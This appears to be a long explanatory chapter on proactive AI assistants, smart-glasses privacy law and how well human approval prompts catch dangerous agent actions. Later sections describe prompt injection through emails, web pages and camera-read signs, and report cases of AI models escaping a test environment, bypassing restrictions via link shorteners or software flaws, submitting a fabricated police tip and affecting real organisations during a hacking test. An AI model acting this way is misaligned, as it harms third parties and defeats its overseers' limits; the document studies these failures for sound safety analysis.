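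Pulse's first users included a group of college students. One of them, Isaac Seiler, had been discussing how to schedule his holidays during a stay in Taiwan. The next day, Pulse suggested planning his breaks around the dates when train tickets went on sale, which he hadn't thought to ask about. But many of the students found Pulse useful only once they started telling it what they wanted, which suggests that its guesses were not good enough by themselves, at least in 2025.

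These are all success stories, and OpenAI chose to publish the students' examples. They show that an unprompted assistant can catch things people miss, but not how often, because nobody reports how many notifications the same users ignored. If a dot sends ten messages a week and one is about a forgotten invoice, most people would put up with the other nine, but if it sends 200, they may stop reading before they reach the invoice.

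Permission requests have a similar drawback. In the dinner demonstration, the owner had to respond twice to get one meal, which is reasonable when money is involved. But someone who hands over dozens of small jobs a day could lose much of the time saved to answering questions, and would have a good reason to grant wider permissions. Karnofsky expected people to relax their checks after experiments had shown that it was safe. A tired user may instead relax them because the questions are annoying, which is closer to what Gwern predicted.

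### Who sets the goals

OpenAI describes a dot as working towards its owner's goals, though the phrase "proactive agent" may suggest that it has its own. How much an assistant decides depends on how much a person has specified in advance.

Someone who schedules a sales summary for every Friday chooses both the task and the time. Since September 2026, ChatGPT users have also been able to set an automation to start when something happens in a connected app. In an example from OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), ChatGPT monitors a channel and prepares a summary when new information arrives. The user chooses the task and the condition, but the timing depends on when other people post. Both automations follow standing instructions, as a thermostat does, though their work takes far more skill.

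A dot whose goal is to keep a presentation up to date has more freedom, because it has to decide which new figures matter, where to look for them and when the slides need changing. In proactive research, a dot also chooses the task, as when the tester's dot looked for unpaid work without being told to.

Even there, the dot was choosing how to be useful to its owner, an aim that came from OpenAI and the owner, and the tester could have deleted the invoice. An assistant would have goals of its own in a stronger sense if it kept pursuing an aim after its owner had rejected it, and these early reports describe no such case.

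A dot learns from feedback how its owner likes to work, so over time it becomes harder to tell the owner's instructions from the dot's guesses. If an owner turns down three evening meetings during a busy month, the dot may save a note that the owner dislikes evening meetings and decline the next one. The note works like a standing instruction, but the owner never gave it and may not know it exists. Xcelcor recommends checking what a dot remembers before approving a sign-in, and the same check would be useful for everything else it does.

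An agent can also cause trouble while pursuing exactly the goal it received. If Anyone Builds It's *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, which accompanies a book on the dangers of advanced AI, cites a case in which OpenAI's o1 model got out of its test environment to fix broken tests. The model was still pursuing its assigned goal, but it used a method that the people running the test did not intend. A standing goal such as "keep the presentation up to date" also leaves it unclear which methods are allowed. The agent may have to decide whether to email a colleague at midnight for a missing figure, or use a number from a confidential file, while the owner is asleep.

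## Glasses, wearables and homes that sense all day

An assistant that reads email gets a clear event whenever a message arrives, but one in a pair of glasses gets a stream of pictures, sound and movement, most of which calls for no help. When the wearer hasn't asked a question, the software has to guess what they want. Someone who stops at a bus stop, for example, may want to know when the next bus leaves, or may be waiting for a friend.

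*AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field, divides the task of offering unprompted help into inferring what the wearer needs, choosing a moment when help won't disrupt them, and selecting something relevant to offer. The glasses also can't run a camera continuously all day, because a battery that could power it would be too heavy to wear on the face.

### How ProAgent rations its camera

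ProAgent, which Yang and colleagues first posted in December 2025, saves power by using always-on motion and location sensors to control how often its camera takes a picture. It runs on commercial augmented-reality glasses, which display text in front of the wearer's eyes, together with a phone and a separate computer. The camera normally takes a picture every 60 seconds, but does so every 5 seconds when the wearer is moving or is near a shop, station, restaurant or similar place.

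Movement alone is a poor guide to whether the wearer needs help, because people move both when walking down a familiar street and when browsing in a shop. A vision-language model therefore examines each picture along with the location, recent speech and notes on the wearer's preferences, and decides whether to help. The camera keeps the faster rate if the model finds a need, and otherwise can return to one picture a minute. After the camera slows down, the software ignores repeated signals from the same sensor for 20 seconds so that the wearer's next step doesn't switch it straight back to the faster rate.

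When the model decides to help, it can use tools to look up information such as bus times and online prices. The advice then has to pass two filters. The first checks whether the wearer is really looking at an object by picking out distinctive points in one video frame and searching for them in the next. If few of them match, the wearer has probably only glanced at the object while walking past, and the software drops the advice. The second compares the wording with that of recent advice and drops anything too similar.

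If the wearer walks past a display of headphones, the model might suggest a price comparison, but the first filter blocks it because the view is changing too fast. If the wearer comes back and studies one pair, the comparison appears. If they are still looking half a minute later and the model suggests the same comparison again, the second filter blocks it.

When the researchers removed both filters, ProAgent displayed nearly twice as many messages, but its overall score for detecting needs hardly changed, so almost half of those messages added very little.

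### What the tests measured

The team used two datasets. One was a public collection of 300 short samples from everyday situations such as shopping, cooking and travel. The other came from 20 volunteers in five cities, who recorded 92 hours of their lives with cameras, microphones, motion sensors and location tracking. The volunteers then watched their own videos and marked when they would have accepted help. These periods lasted 2.8 minutes on average, so ProAgent's typical delay of 4.5 seconds hardly mattered.

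The researchers compared ProAgent with five alternatives, which they adapted from earlier systems and gave models of the same size. Three turned pictures into text and then reasoned about the text, and two used a single vision-language model throughout. On the volunteers' recordings, ProAgent's accuracy was up to 27.7 per cent higher, its rate of false detections (help that nobody needed) up to 20.5 per cent lower, and its rate of missed needs up to 9.2 per cent lower. Each figure is the gap between ProAgent and the weakest alternative on that measure.

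Of the same 20 volunteers, about 85 per cent were satisfied with the help and willing to use such a system daily, and 75 per cent found the content useful. Nobody called it intrusive, though a quarter were neutral on that question. The volunteers liked concrete information, such as an arrival time, and disliked systems that only asked whether they needed help.

These ratings are encouraging, but the volunteers were students and researchers with an average age of 24, and 90 per cent had never used a proactive assistant. They rated help that the systems had generated from captured data, and people may feel differently about a message in a quiet test than about one of dozens during a working day.

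Some errors came from differences in taste. One volunteer wanted price comparisons for phones but not for groceries, and others did not want timetables for bus stops they never used. When ProAgent learned from spoken feedback, its false detections fell by 5.8 per cent. The volunteers' labels were also imperfect. Some volunteers had not marked a moment when they needed a reminder to stand up, but accepted the reminder once they read it.

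Power remains a problem. ProAgent increased hourly battery use by 12.1 per cent on one model of glasses, compared with leaving them idle. The team still attached external power packs for longer sessions, and some volunteers wore chest cameras because these could record for longer.

### Why rare needs lead to many false alarms

An assistant can be right about nearly every moment of the day and still be wrong about half the times it speaks. Suppose it checks once a minute for 16 waking hours, which makes 960 checks, and the wearer really needs help at 10 of them. It detects 90 per cent of those needs, so it offers help correctly 9 times. At the other 950 checks it has a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, which produces 9.5 unwanted interruptions on average. The unwanted share is

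9.5 / (9 + 9.5) = 51 per cent.

Better detection would barely change this. If the assistant detected all 10 needs, 49 per cent of its interruptions would still be unwanted. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent would reduce that share to about 10 per cent, because moments when nobody needs help outnumber moments when someone does by 95 to 1.

More frequent checks make the problem worse. If the assistant checks every 5 seconds during two hours of walking and shopping, the day's total rises to 2,280 checks. With the same 10 needs and the same error rates, there would be about 23 false alarms, and 72 per cent of interruptions would be unwanted.

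This calculation treats every check as a separate chance to go wrong, but 12 pictures of the same shelf will tend to produce the same mistake 12 times. The true number of interruptions would be lower only if a filter for repeated advice reduced these to one message.

Horvitz's rule for acting unasked helps show when a 51 per cent share is tolerable. If about half of the messages are unwanted, they are worth sending only when a wanted message does at least slightly more good than an unwanted one does harm. A bus time in the corner of a lens probably meets that test because the wearer can ignore it, but a voice that interrupts a conversation may not.

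### Offering help quietly, and at the right moment

Google's researchers focused on making interruptions less disruptive. *Sensible Agent* (Du and Lee, 2025) describes a prototype that chooses both what to offer and how to offer it. A wearer whose hands are busy cooking can accept a suggestion by nodding. In a noisy place, the prototype can show an icon instead of speaking.

Ten people tried it in 12 scenarios, such as reading a menu or visiting a museum, and compared it with an assistant that waited for spoken questions. They rated its mental demand at 21.1 out of 100, against 65.0 for the voice assistant, and gave it a preference score of 6.0 out of 7, against 3.8. It was slower, taking 28.5 seconds per interaction instead of 16.4, because it made an offer and waited for the person to confirm it.

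The study is good evidence that nodding is easier than composing a question. But it tested ten people in 12 scenarios, each built around a task an assistant could help with, so it cannot show how often the prototype would interrupt someone during an ordinary afternoon.

*Vinci2* (Gong, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduced EgoServe, a newer test that comes closer to that. It has about 3,400 opportunities to help in 128 hours of first-person video. An assistant has to step in at about the right time with the right kind of help, such as a safety warning, the next step in a recipe or a reminder of an unfinished task. The score combines the share of opportunities the assistant catches with the share of its interventions that are correct. An assistant that got 8 per cent on both would score 8 out of 100.

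OpenAI's GPT-5-mini scored 4.7. The team's own system, which used the same model with a searchable memory of earlier events, scored 8.0. The memory helped most where the assistant had to connect different days, for example to suggest a better routine. It did not help with immediate dangers, on which GPT-5-mini alone did slightly better. Both were poor at detecting the wearer's mistakes.

The two tests define a correct answer differently, which may help explain why EgoServe's scores are so low when ProAgent's volunteers were satisfied. ProAgent's volunteers marked the periods when they would have accepted help. In EgoServe, another AI model proposed the opportunities to help from written descriptions of the videos and people checked them, so the test may penalise help that the wearer would have welcomed. It also allows a margin of only 10 to 60 seconds around each opportunity.

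*ProactEgoMem* (Liao, Kokowski and colleagues, 2026) sets an even stricter standard. It tests whether an assistant can keep track of things its wearer may forget, such as a running tap or where they last put a hammer, and its main timing measure allows an error of 0.2 seconds. Even the strongest models tested, including GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, failed to record such things promptly and accurately. These models are well behind the best of late 2026, so the results are better evidence that the task is difficult than of the limits of what AI can do on it.

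### What products on sale record

Most products on sale do much less on their own than ProAgent. They wait for a spoken phrase or a movement, and few interpret the wearer's day.

| Product | What runs all the time | What it does unasked | Where the data goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ray-Ban Meta glasses | Microphones listening for "Hey Meta" | Little: the wearer starts photos, videos and questions | The wearer's phone; AI requests go to Meta |
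| Bee wristband, from a company Amazon bought in 2025 | A microphone that follows conversations | Writes summaries and suggests reminders | The company's servers |
| Apple Watch | Motion and heart-rate sensors | Can call the emergency services after a hard fall | Fall detection runs on the watch |
| Amazon Echo speaker | A microphone listening for its wake word | Little, apart from routines its owner has set up | Requests go to Amazon |
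| Video doorbell | A motion detector | Records a clip and alerts the owner | Usually the maker's servers |

The wristband records more continuously than the other products but only makes suggestions. The watch takes a more serious action by placing a call, but only for one rare event that is fairly easy to recognise, and the wearer can cancel the call. Glasses that watched continuously and were free to act would need far better judgement than either.

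Germany's Hamburg data protection authority examined in detail the first-generation Ray-Ban Meta glasses, which have a 12-megapixel camera and five microphones. According to PPC Land (2026), the glasses responded to "Hey Meta" almost only when the wearer said it, and false activations were rare, though "metamorphosis" could cause one. Wearers found it harder to control what happened after activation, because deleting their chats with the assistant did not remove the same questions from a separate voice log, which had its own menu.

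People may also see the recordings. *Meta AI Glasses Footage Reviewed by Humans, Including Intimate Moments* (Ticong, 2026) cites a BBC report in which outsourced workers who label data for Meta's AI described seeing deeply personal footage.

The Dutch data protection authority tested six pairs of AI camera glasses in September and October 2026 and did not name the brands. *The Dutch data protection authority's tests of six AI camera glasses* (2026) reports that every AI feature tested sent data to outside servers, mostly beyond the EU. One pair contacted a server in China, although its privacy statement listed Singapore. Several pairs had a flaw that let a nearby stranger take control of them and download pictures without a password.

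The authority also found that the glasses' advice could be dangerous. In a simulated resuscitation, one pair repeatedly told its wearer that an ambulance was on the way when nobody had called one, according to Hart van Nederland's *AP waarschuwt gebruikers voor gevaren van AI-camerabrillen* (2026). A wearer who believed it might not have phoned for help.

### Can bystanders tell that glasses are recording?

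Wearers can decide whether to accept these risks, but the people around them usually have no say. Makers' main safeguard for bystanders is a small light on the frame that comes on during recording. Meta says its camera switches off if something covers the light.

The Hamburg investigators found the light practically invisible outdoors or in direct sunlight. On second-generation glasses, it did not come on when the wearer was only asking Meta's assistant about their surroundings. Some stickers and paints hid the light from bystanders but let enough daylight reach the sensor to keep the camera working. Because the glasses checked for a cover only when a video began, the wearer could also cover the light a moment later and keep filming.

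The Dutch tests had similar results. Only one of the six pairs had a light that stood out from some distance in everyday conditions, and five kept recording after testers covered the light. IO+'s *Consumer Association warns* (2026) reports that the Dutch Consumers' Association also found that wearers could fairly easily film people without their realising it. A light that is invisible in sunshine cannot warn many people in a sunny street, but none of these findings shows what share of passers-by notice a light. Measuring that would take an experiment on people who were not expecting one.

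Makers could fix some of these faults. The one pair that stopped recording shows that glasses can detect a covered light. In July 2026 Meta announced that its glasses would disable the camera if someone tampered with or destroyed the light. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, wants brighter lights, sounds or spoken cues, according to Telecompaper's *EU privacy board calls for smart glasses to make clear sign*.

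Bystanders have also tried to protect themselves. An open-source app called Nearby Glasses detects Bluetooth signals from several brands of smart glasses. It can warn that glasses are close, but cannot determine whether they are recording.

A proactive assistant would make any signal that warns bystanders about filming less useful. Someone who films with today's glasses chooses when to film and could announce it. ProAgent's camera takes up to 720 pictures an hour without the wearer doing anything, and it takes the most when the wearer is moving or near shops and stations, where there are often other people. A light or sound every five seconds would annoy people, and they would soon ignore it. Yang and colleagues suggest such signals but did not test them on bystanders.

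Facial recognition would add to the risks. The Hamburg investigators found that Meta's app contained empty database tables for grouping faces, but they found no sign that the feature was running. In June 2026, the magazine WIRED and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported that people could manually trigger facial recognition software on the glasses. Meta changed the software later that month.

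### Who needs permission?

People already film strangers with phones, and a government can reasonably apply the same rules to glasses, as Singapore does. The objection is that other people can see someone raise a phone and can turn away or complain, but glasses can film without that visible gesture.

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, exempts purely personal or household activity. The European Data Protection Board's *Statement on Smart glasses*, adopted in October 2026, applies this exemption to a wearer who shares a picture only with a relative or friend, but not to one who posts the picture publicly or uses the glasses for work.

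Hamburg's authority reads the exemption more narrowly. It compares a commuter whose glasses analyse strangers to someone operating a body camera. Such a wearer needs a legal basis for recording, and consent counts only if people know beforehand what will happen. According to MLex's summary in *Meta AI Glasses use will usually breach EU privacy rules* (2026), the authority therefore concluded that wearers generally may not record anyone outside their close family and friends.

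Meta also trains AI models on European wearers' conversations with its assistant unless the wearers opt out. In Hamburg's view, a wearer who leaves this setting on loses the household exemption and shares legal responsibility with Meta. The reasoning is strong for bystanders, who have no account with Meta and no realistic way to object in advance, but it is harsh on wearers, who may become liable through a default setting they never noticed. The EDPB focuses more on companies, which it says have their own duty to inform people and cannot rely on wearers to fulfil it.

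New Zealand is more permissive. Its Privacy Commissioner (2026) advises wearers to tell people they are recording, whether or not the recording light is on, but says personal use will generally not break the law unless it is "highly offensive". A video of strangers in a café could therefore be lawful in Auckland but unlawful in Hamburg.

### What regulators have done so far

Most action up to early December 2026 consisted of advice, complaints and lawsuits.

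- **June:** France's regulator, the CNIL, warned of the risks and announced an action plan.
- **August:** HateAid (2026), a German human rights organisation, filed a criminal complaint against the managers of Meta's Irish subsidiary, Ray-Ban, Oakley and several retailers, and called for a ban on sales of one model.
- **September:** The Dutch authority urged hospitals, courts and religious buildings to forbid camera glasses in their house rules, according to Dagblad010's *AP waarschuwt voor filmen met camerabril* (2026).
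- **19 November:** The Dutch authority advised consumers not to buy general-purpose AI camera glasses for now.
- **24 November:** A federation of German consumer organisations announced a lawsuit against Ray-Ban, arguing that its online shop fails to tell buyers that they may be legally responsible for data about other people. It has also begun proceedings against Meta.

Germany already bans devices whose design makes them especially suitable for secret recording. The agency that enforces the ban considers glasses with an indicator light to be exempt. The Bundesrat, which represents the state governments, has asked for a wider ban on devices that are technically able to record unnoticed. The difference matters because a sticker can hide many of these lights, and Chinese reporters found such stickers on sale for as little as 2 yuan (less than half a US dollar).

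EU member states support changes to the GDPR that would explicitly recognise a company's "legitimate interest" as a basis for training AI and remove people's unconditional right to object (Soares, 2026, *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage*). Hamburg's conclusion about training may no longer hold if these changes pass. Meanwhile, Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain have called for a joint EU position on the glasses, citing facial recognition and the lack of protection for bystanders.

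Cameras fixed to houses cause more familiar disputes. Heijungs (2026), in *Deurbelcamera’s, burenruzie of massasurveillance*, counts 553 complaints about neighbours' cameras and doorbells in the Netherlands in 2025. Many were escalated quarrels between neighbours, and a complaint alone rarely gave the regulator enough information to judge whether a camera was legal. But a neighbour can at least see a doorbell and know whose it is, which is seldom possible with smart glasses worn on a train.

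### What blind users gain

Glasses that describe the surroundings can give a blind person information that sighted people get by looking, such as the number on an approaching bus or an obstacle on the pavement. They also leave both hands free for a cane or a guide dog. In July 2026 Meta donated 15,000 pairs to visually impaired adults in Ireland.

Unprompted help is especially valuable to blind wearers, because they cannot ask about an obstacle they do not know is there. In Horvitz's terms, the benefit of a correct warning is large, so the assistant should speak up on weaker evidence, and the wearer may accept more false alarms. Mistakes can also do more harm, because a blind wearer cannot check a wrong bus number with a glance, as a sighted wearer can.

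Hamburg's authority accepts that a blind wearer's interest in finding their way and taking part in social life may sometimes outweigh a bystander's privacy. It adds that a cane, a guide dog or an armband often makes these wearers recognisable, so bystanders get some of the notice that the light doesn't provide. It would still judge each case separately. The Bundesrat also wants to exempt assistive devices from its wider ban. House rules may not include such an exception, and a hospital that forbids all camera glasses could stop a blind patient from using them to find the right ward.

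Processing pictures locally would help both blind wearers and bystanders. ProAgent can run without the cloud, but its model took about 3.9 seconds to reason on a small portable computer, compared with 0.5 seconds on a powerful server. A 3.9-second delay is short enough for giving a bus time but too long for warning about a kerb one step away. Local processing would keep bystanders' faces away from foreign servers, human reviewers and AI training, although bystanders could not check that it was happening.

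## What human approval of agents catches and what it misses

Many agents that can send messages, change files or spend money first show the user an approval prompt, a request to allow one particular action. If the user reads every prompt carefully, the agent can do only what the user has agreed to. The best evidence on how people treat these prompts comes from programmers, who were the first to use agents in large numbers. Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which sells such agents and benefits if customers are comfortable letting them run without interruption.

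### How programmers supervise Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, reads and edits files and runs commands on its user's computer. In early 2026 it asked permission for each action by default, but users could turn on full auto-approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people's habits changed with experience.

Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval about 20 per cent of the time, compared with more than 40 per cent among users with 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5 per cent of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9 per cent among more experienced users. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.

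Anthropic's explanation is that beginners approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

The reasons for interrupting only partly support this. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32 per cent, the user wanted to supply missing technical information or a correction, and in 17 per cent Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Stopping a dangerous action was not among the five most common reasons. Interruptions show that people were following the work, but they are weak evidence that those people would notice a harmful command. People also have more time to interrupt an agent that runs for longer without asking. Some of the rise in auto-approval could come from cautious people giving up on the product long before their 750th session.

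Anthropic also looked at agents that its customers had built on its models. It could not follow these from start to finish, so it sampled 998,481 individual tool calls. People were involved in some way in 87 per cent of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67 per cent of calls on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

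Anthropic estimated that 73 per cent of calls in the whole sample had a person involved in some way and that only 0.8 per cent were irreversible, such as an email to a customer. Being "involved in some way" can mean much less than approving the action. Claude made the classifications, and privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the underlying data. The researchers checked Claude's judgements by hand on other data and found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats its estimates of involvement as an upper limit. Anthropic could also miss some human review, because a customer may check an agent's work later in a separate program.

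The 0.8 per cent is a share of calls, not of agents. If an agent edits files 199 times and then emails a customer on each run, only 0.5 per cent of its calls are irreversible, but it does something irreversible every time it runs. In the sample, 0.8 per cent comes to about 8,000 calls. Some of those were probably tests, which Anthropic could not distinguish from real use. Nearly half of the calls in the sample were for software engineering, where people can usually test a change before releasing it, so the figures may not hold for agents that handle money or medical records. The figures also cover only one company's models over a few months.

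### One dangerous command among the routine ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes an experiment that directly tested whether people notice a bad request. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor changed the text of one approval prompt to show a clearly dangerous command. Nothing harmful could run, whatever the tester chose.

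Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, an automated check in Claude Code. Auto mode uses a classifier to block actions that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems, and lets other actions go ahead. When it blocks an action, Claude usually finds a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

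In Anthropic's counts, people stopped 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands and auto mode stopped 89 per cent. The counts also show how often the two agreed.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both checks together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 per cent, hardly more than auto mode alone. People caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, about 5 per cent, well below their rate for all the commands. Those 116 commands seem to have been harder for people to catch too. When two checks tend to miss the same commands, combining them helps less than their separate catch rates would lead one to expect.

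People also rejected a smaller share of the dangerous commands as they saw more prompts, falling from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed the same. Bainbridge would have expected this approval fatigue, which resembles the inattention of backup drivers in cars that nearly always steer correctly. Anthropic does not explain how the vendor chose when to insert the dangerous command, so part of the drop could have another cause, such as the people who click through prompts fastest reaching the 50th soonest.

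### What the experiment leaves open

The testers were working on somebody else's code in an artificial environment, so a mistake would not have harmed them. A programmer whose own files are at risk may read more carefully. On the other hand, the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which ought to have made them more careful than a person working alone.

Evidence from real use suggests that many programmers do not read commands closely either. By June 2026, nearly half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skipped all permission checks. Even users who review prompts carefully get no chance to reject the commands that these settings let through.

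Users approved 97 per cent of the prompts they did see. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many were clicking by reflex, but the figure doesn't prove it, because most commands are safe and even a perfect reviewer would approve 99 per cent of them if one in 100 were dangerous.

When Claude presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for a single action. Plans appear less often, describe the work in ordinary language and cover choices on which the user has an opinion. A single action may be a line of code whose effect depends on files the user has not looked at. But users probably reject many plans out of preference, for example because they would rather fix the fault another way. The higher rejection rate shows that people read plans, but not necessarily that they catch the dangerous ones.

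The experiment also reports only how often auto mode let dangerous commands through, not how often it blocked safe ones. Both matter, because a check that blocked every command would have stopped all 1,053 dangerous ones and been useless. Anthropic gives only indirect evidence of how often auto mode blocks safe commands. At Gusto, a payroll company that uses auto mode, about 10 per cent of sessions include at least one block, which does not sound like a great burden.

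Anthropic also examined real sessions, but only those its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with auto mode. The difference is in the same direction as in the experiment. These percentages do not measure the risk per session, because they depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flag. Users also chose which mode to use, so the mode may not explain the difference.

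Inside Anthropic, auto mode has blocked actions that could have looked like reasonable next steps to a busy person. In one case, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. In another, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and it chose a role with full administrative control. Each action would have been harmful because it didn't match the request. A classifier can check every action for that mismatch without the boredom that affects human reviewers.

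### Instructions hidden in outside data

An agent can also take a harmful action because an outsider told it to. To be useful, it has to read emails, web pages and files that other people wrote, any of which may contain false instructions, known as a prompt injection. These are hard to guard against because a language model receives the user's request and the outside text as tokens in the same input. Training can teach the model to treat them differently, but no fixed barrier separates them.

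Every new source of data, including a camera, therefore gives strangers another way to reach the agent. A vision-language model interprets the words in a picture, so a poster, a label or a sheet of paper left on a desk could contain an instruction. This text is harder to block than email from unknown senders, because someone wearing smart glasses cannot choose what is written on every wall they pass. In a shopping street, ProAgent's camera would photograph a great deal of text written by strangers.

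Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, and in July 2026 the company ran 72 scenarios ten times each. A successful attack would have caused something irreversible, such as fraud or the theft of private data. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Without auto mode or any other permission checks, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09 per cent of the time on average. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 5.83 per cent of attempts with the automatic review in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and in 19.03 per cent when the model had full access.

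The comparison between companies needs some caution because the attacks were tuned against an older Claude model and may work differently on another company's models. The attacks and scenarios were still new to every model tested, since the older model was not in the test and Trajectory Labs had not shared the scenarios with Anthropic. The test also left out safeguards that both companies build into their own browser tools, and OpenAI released a new version of its review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

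A score of zero also does not mean that the risk is zero. If the 720 attempts had been independent, the lack of any success would show with 95 per cent confidence that the true success rate is below about 0.4 per cent, by the method Kalra and Paddock used for driverless cars. But the attempts were not fully independent, because each of the 72 scenarios ran ten times. If repeats of a scenario nearly always end the same way, the test is closer to 72 attempts, and the limit rises to about 4 per cent. Both limits apply only to attacks like the ones tested, and a real attacker can keep changing an attack until it works.

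A low success rate can still matter because sending the same text to many people costs almost nothing. If a million agents with no extra checks read a message that works 0.09 per cent of the time, about 900 of them follow it.

In some scenarios, the model operated a web browser from screenshots, and OpenAI's models did worse on browser tasks. These scenarios are the closest the test comes to having a model read text through a camera. The test doesn't show how well smart glasses or a robot would resist an instruction on a sign, where the model also has to judge whether the sign was meant for its user.

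Approval prompts are a poor defence against instructions hidden in outside material. The user sees only the resulting action, which may look like part of the job and appears among dozens of ordinary ones. Developers rely more on training models to ignore such instructions, scanning incoming text and adding a warning when it looks suspicious, and checking whether each action fits what the user asked for.

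In a blog post, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) agreed that auto mode is better than asking people to approve everything, because constant requests do not lead to safe behaviour. But he pointed out that 11 per cent of the dangerous commands still got through, and he wanted more independent confirmation of the results on prompt injection. He doubted that any check on an agent's actions could recognise harm in third-party software that the agent had an ordinary reason to run. He would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could do damage. OpenAI applies the same idea when it gives a dot read-only access during unprompted research, though this limit also prevents some of the work people want agents to do.

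### A false tip about a murder

Models can also do harm when nobody attacks them and no dangerous command appears. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted an invented tip about an unsolved killing to a Philadelphia police website.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of the incident, which happened during an automated test. The model had to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. Its instructions were never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they did not forbid submitting forms. On a page about a real case, the model filled in the tip form and wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named there, though the page contained no description.

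The police website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police. Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police learned of it from Anthropic on Wednesday 7 October, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". By these dates, Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and another nine to tell the police.

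The log existed from the first night, but it could not protect anyone until someone read it. Review after the event can prevent a mistake from happening again and sometimes limit the damage. In this case a spam filter limited the damage by blocking the tip, which could as easily have reached a detective.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published two days after the company told the police, groups this case with others in four categories:

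- running commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting round a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to avoid limits on the tool that fetches web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal and most of the behaviour as "persistence", in which Claude cannot finish a task and works around a restriction instead of stopping. The false tip seems to be a different problem, because nothing had blocked the model. It treated a page about a real death as material for an exercise.

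These cases do not show how often such behaviour occurs. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, notes that Anthropic did not publish the number of incidents, the number of transcripts it had reviewed or the share of runs affected. While the review continued, Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that new monitoring tools reliably catch such behaviour. The tools blocked every case in the report, but it is easier to build a tool that catches a known mistake than one that catches an unfamiliar one.

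In a test, Britain's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual safeguards against hacking off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, about one in five, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. Because the conditions were unusual, this rate should not be applied to an agent with a very different task, such as sorting email. The test does show how far a capable model may go in pursuit of a goal when it faces few restrictions.

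### How much should agents do without approval?

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, a 2025 paper by Mitchell and colleagues, takes the most restrictive position. They argue that the risk to people increases as they give up more control to an agent. They define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond limits set in advance. They prefer semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control.

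The British test supports them, since the model had a broad goal, a live connection and few safeguards. The October cases do too, since models found ways around the limits they had. Claude Code routinely writes and runs its own code, and whether it counts as fully autonomous on this definition depends on whether its limits hold. A missing tool or a closed network connection is a much firmer limit than the instructions, which did not cover a police tip form.

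The claim that risk rises with autonomy needs qualifying. In Anthropic's February study, Claude scored groups of similar tool calls from 1 to 10 for autonomy and risk. Routine checks that a computer system was working scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while moving containers of reactive chemicals in a laboratory scored only 2.9 for autonomy but 4.8 for risk. The scores are rough judgements, and people may deliberately supervise dangerous work more closely. Even so, a rule based only on autonomy would restrict the system checks before the chemical handling. In the August experiment, testers formally controlled every command but stopped fewer than one dangerous command in seven, so a person's control should be judged by whether it has any effect.

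A second view is that agents may do routine work alone but need a person's approval for anything consequential. Fortune (2026) quotes Kok Tin Gan, who runs the security company NyxLab, as saying that keeping AI under control increasingly means deciding what authority it has and "which actions require approval". This fits Horvitz's rule for when a program should ask.

Asking for approval only when an action is irreversible would also greatly reduce the number of prompts. If an agent made 500 tool calls a day and 0.8 per cent of them were irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample, its user would review four requests instead of 500. People should do better with four, since they caught more dangerous commands before fatigue set in. But even early in a session they missed about 83 per cent of those commands, so the requests also have to be easy to understand. The 39 per cent rejection rate for plans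 suggests that people pay more attention when they can see what they are deciding, but none of these studies tested rare, plainly worded requests about people's own money or messages.

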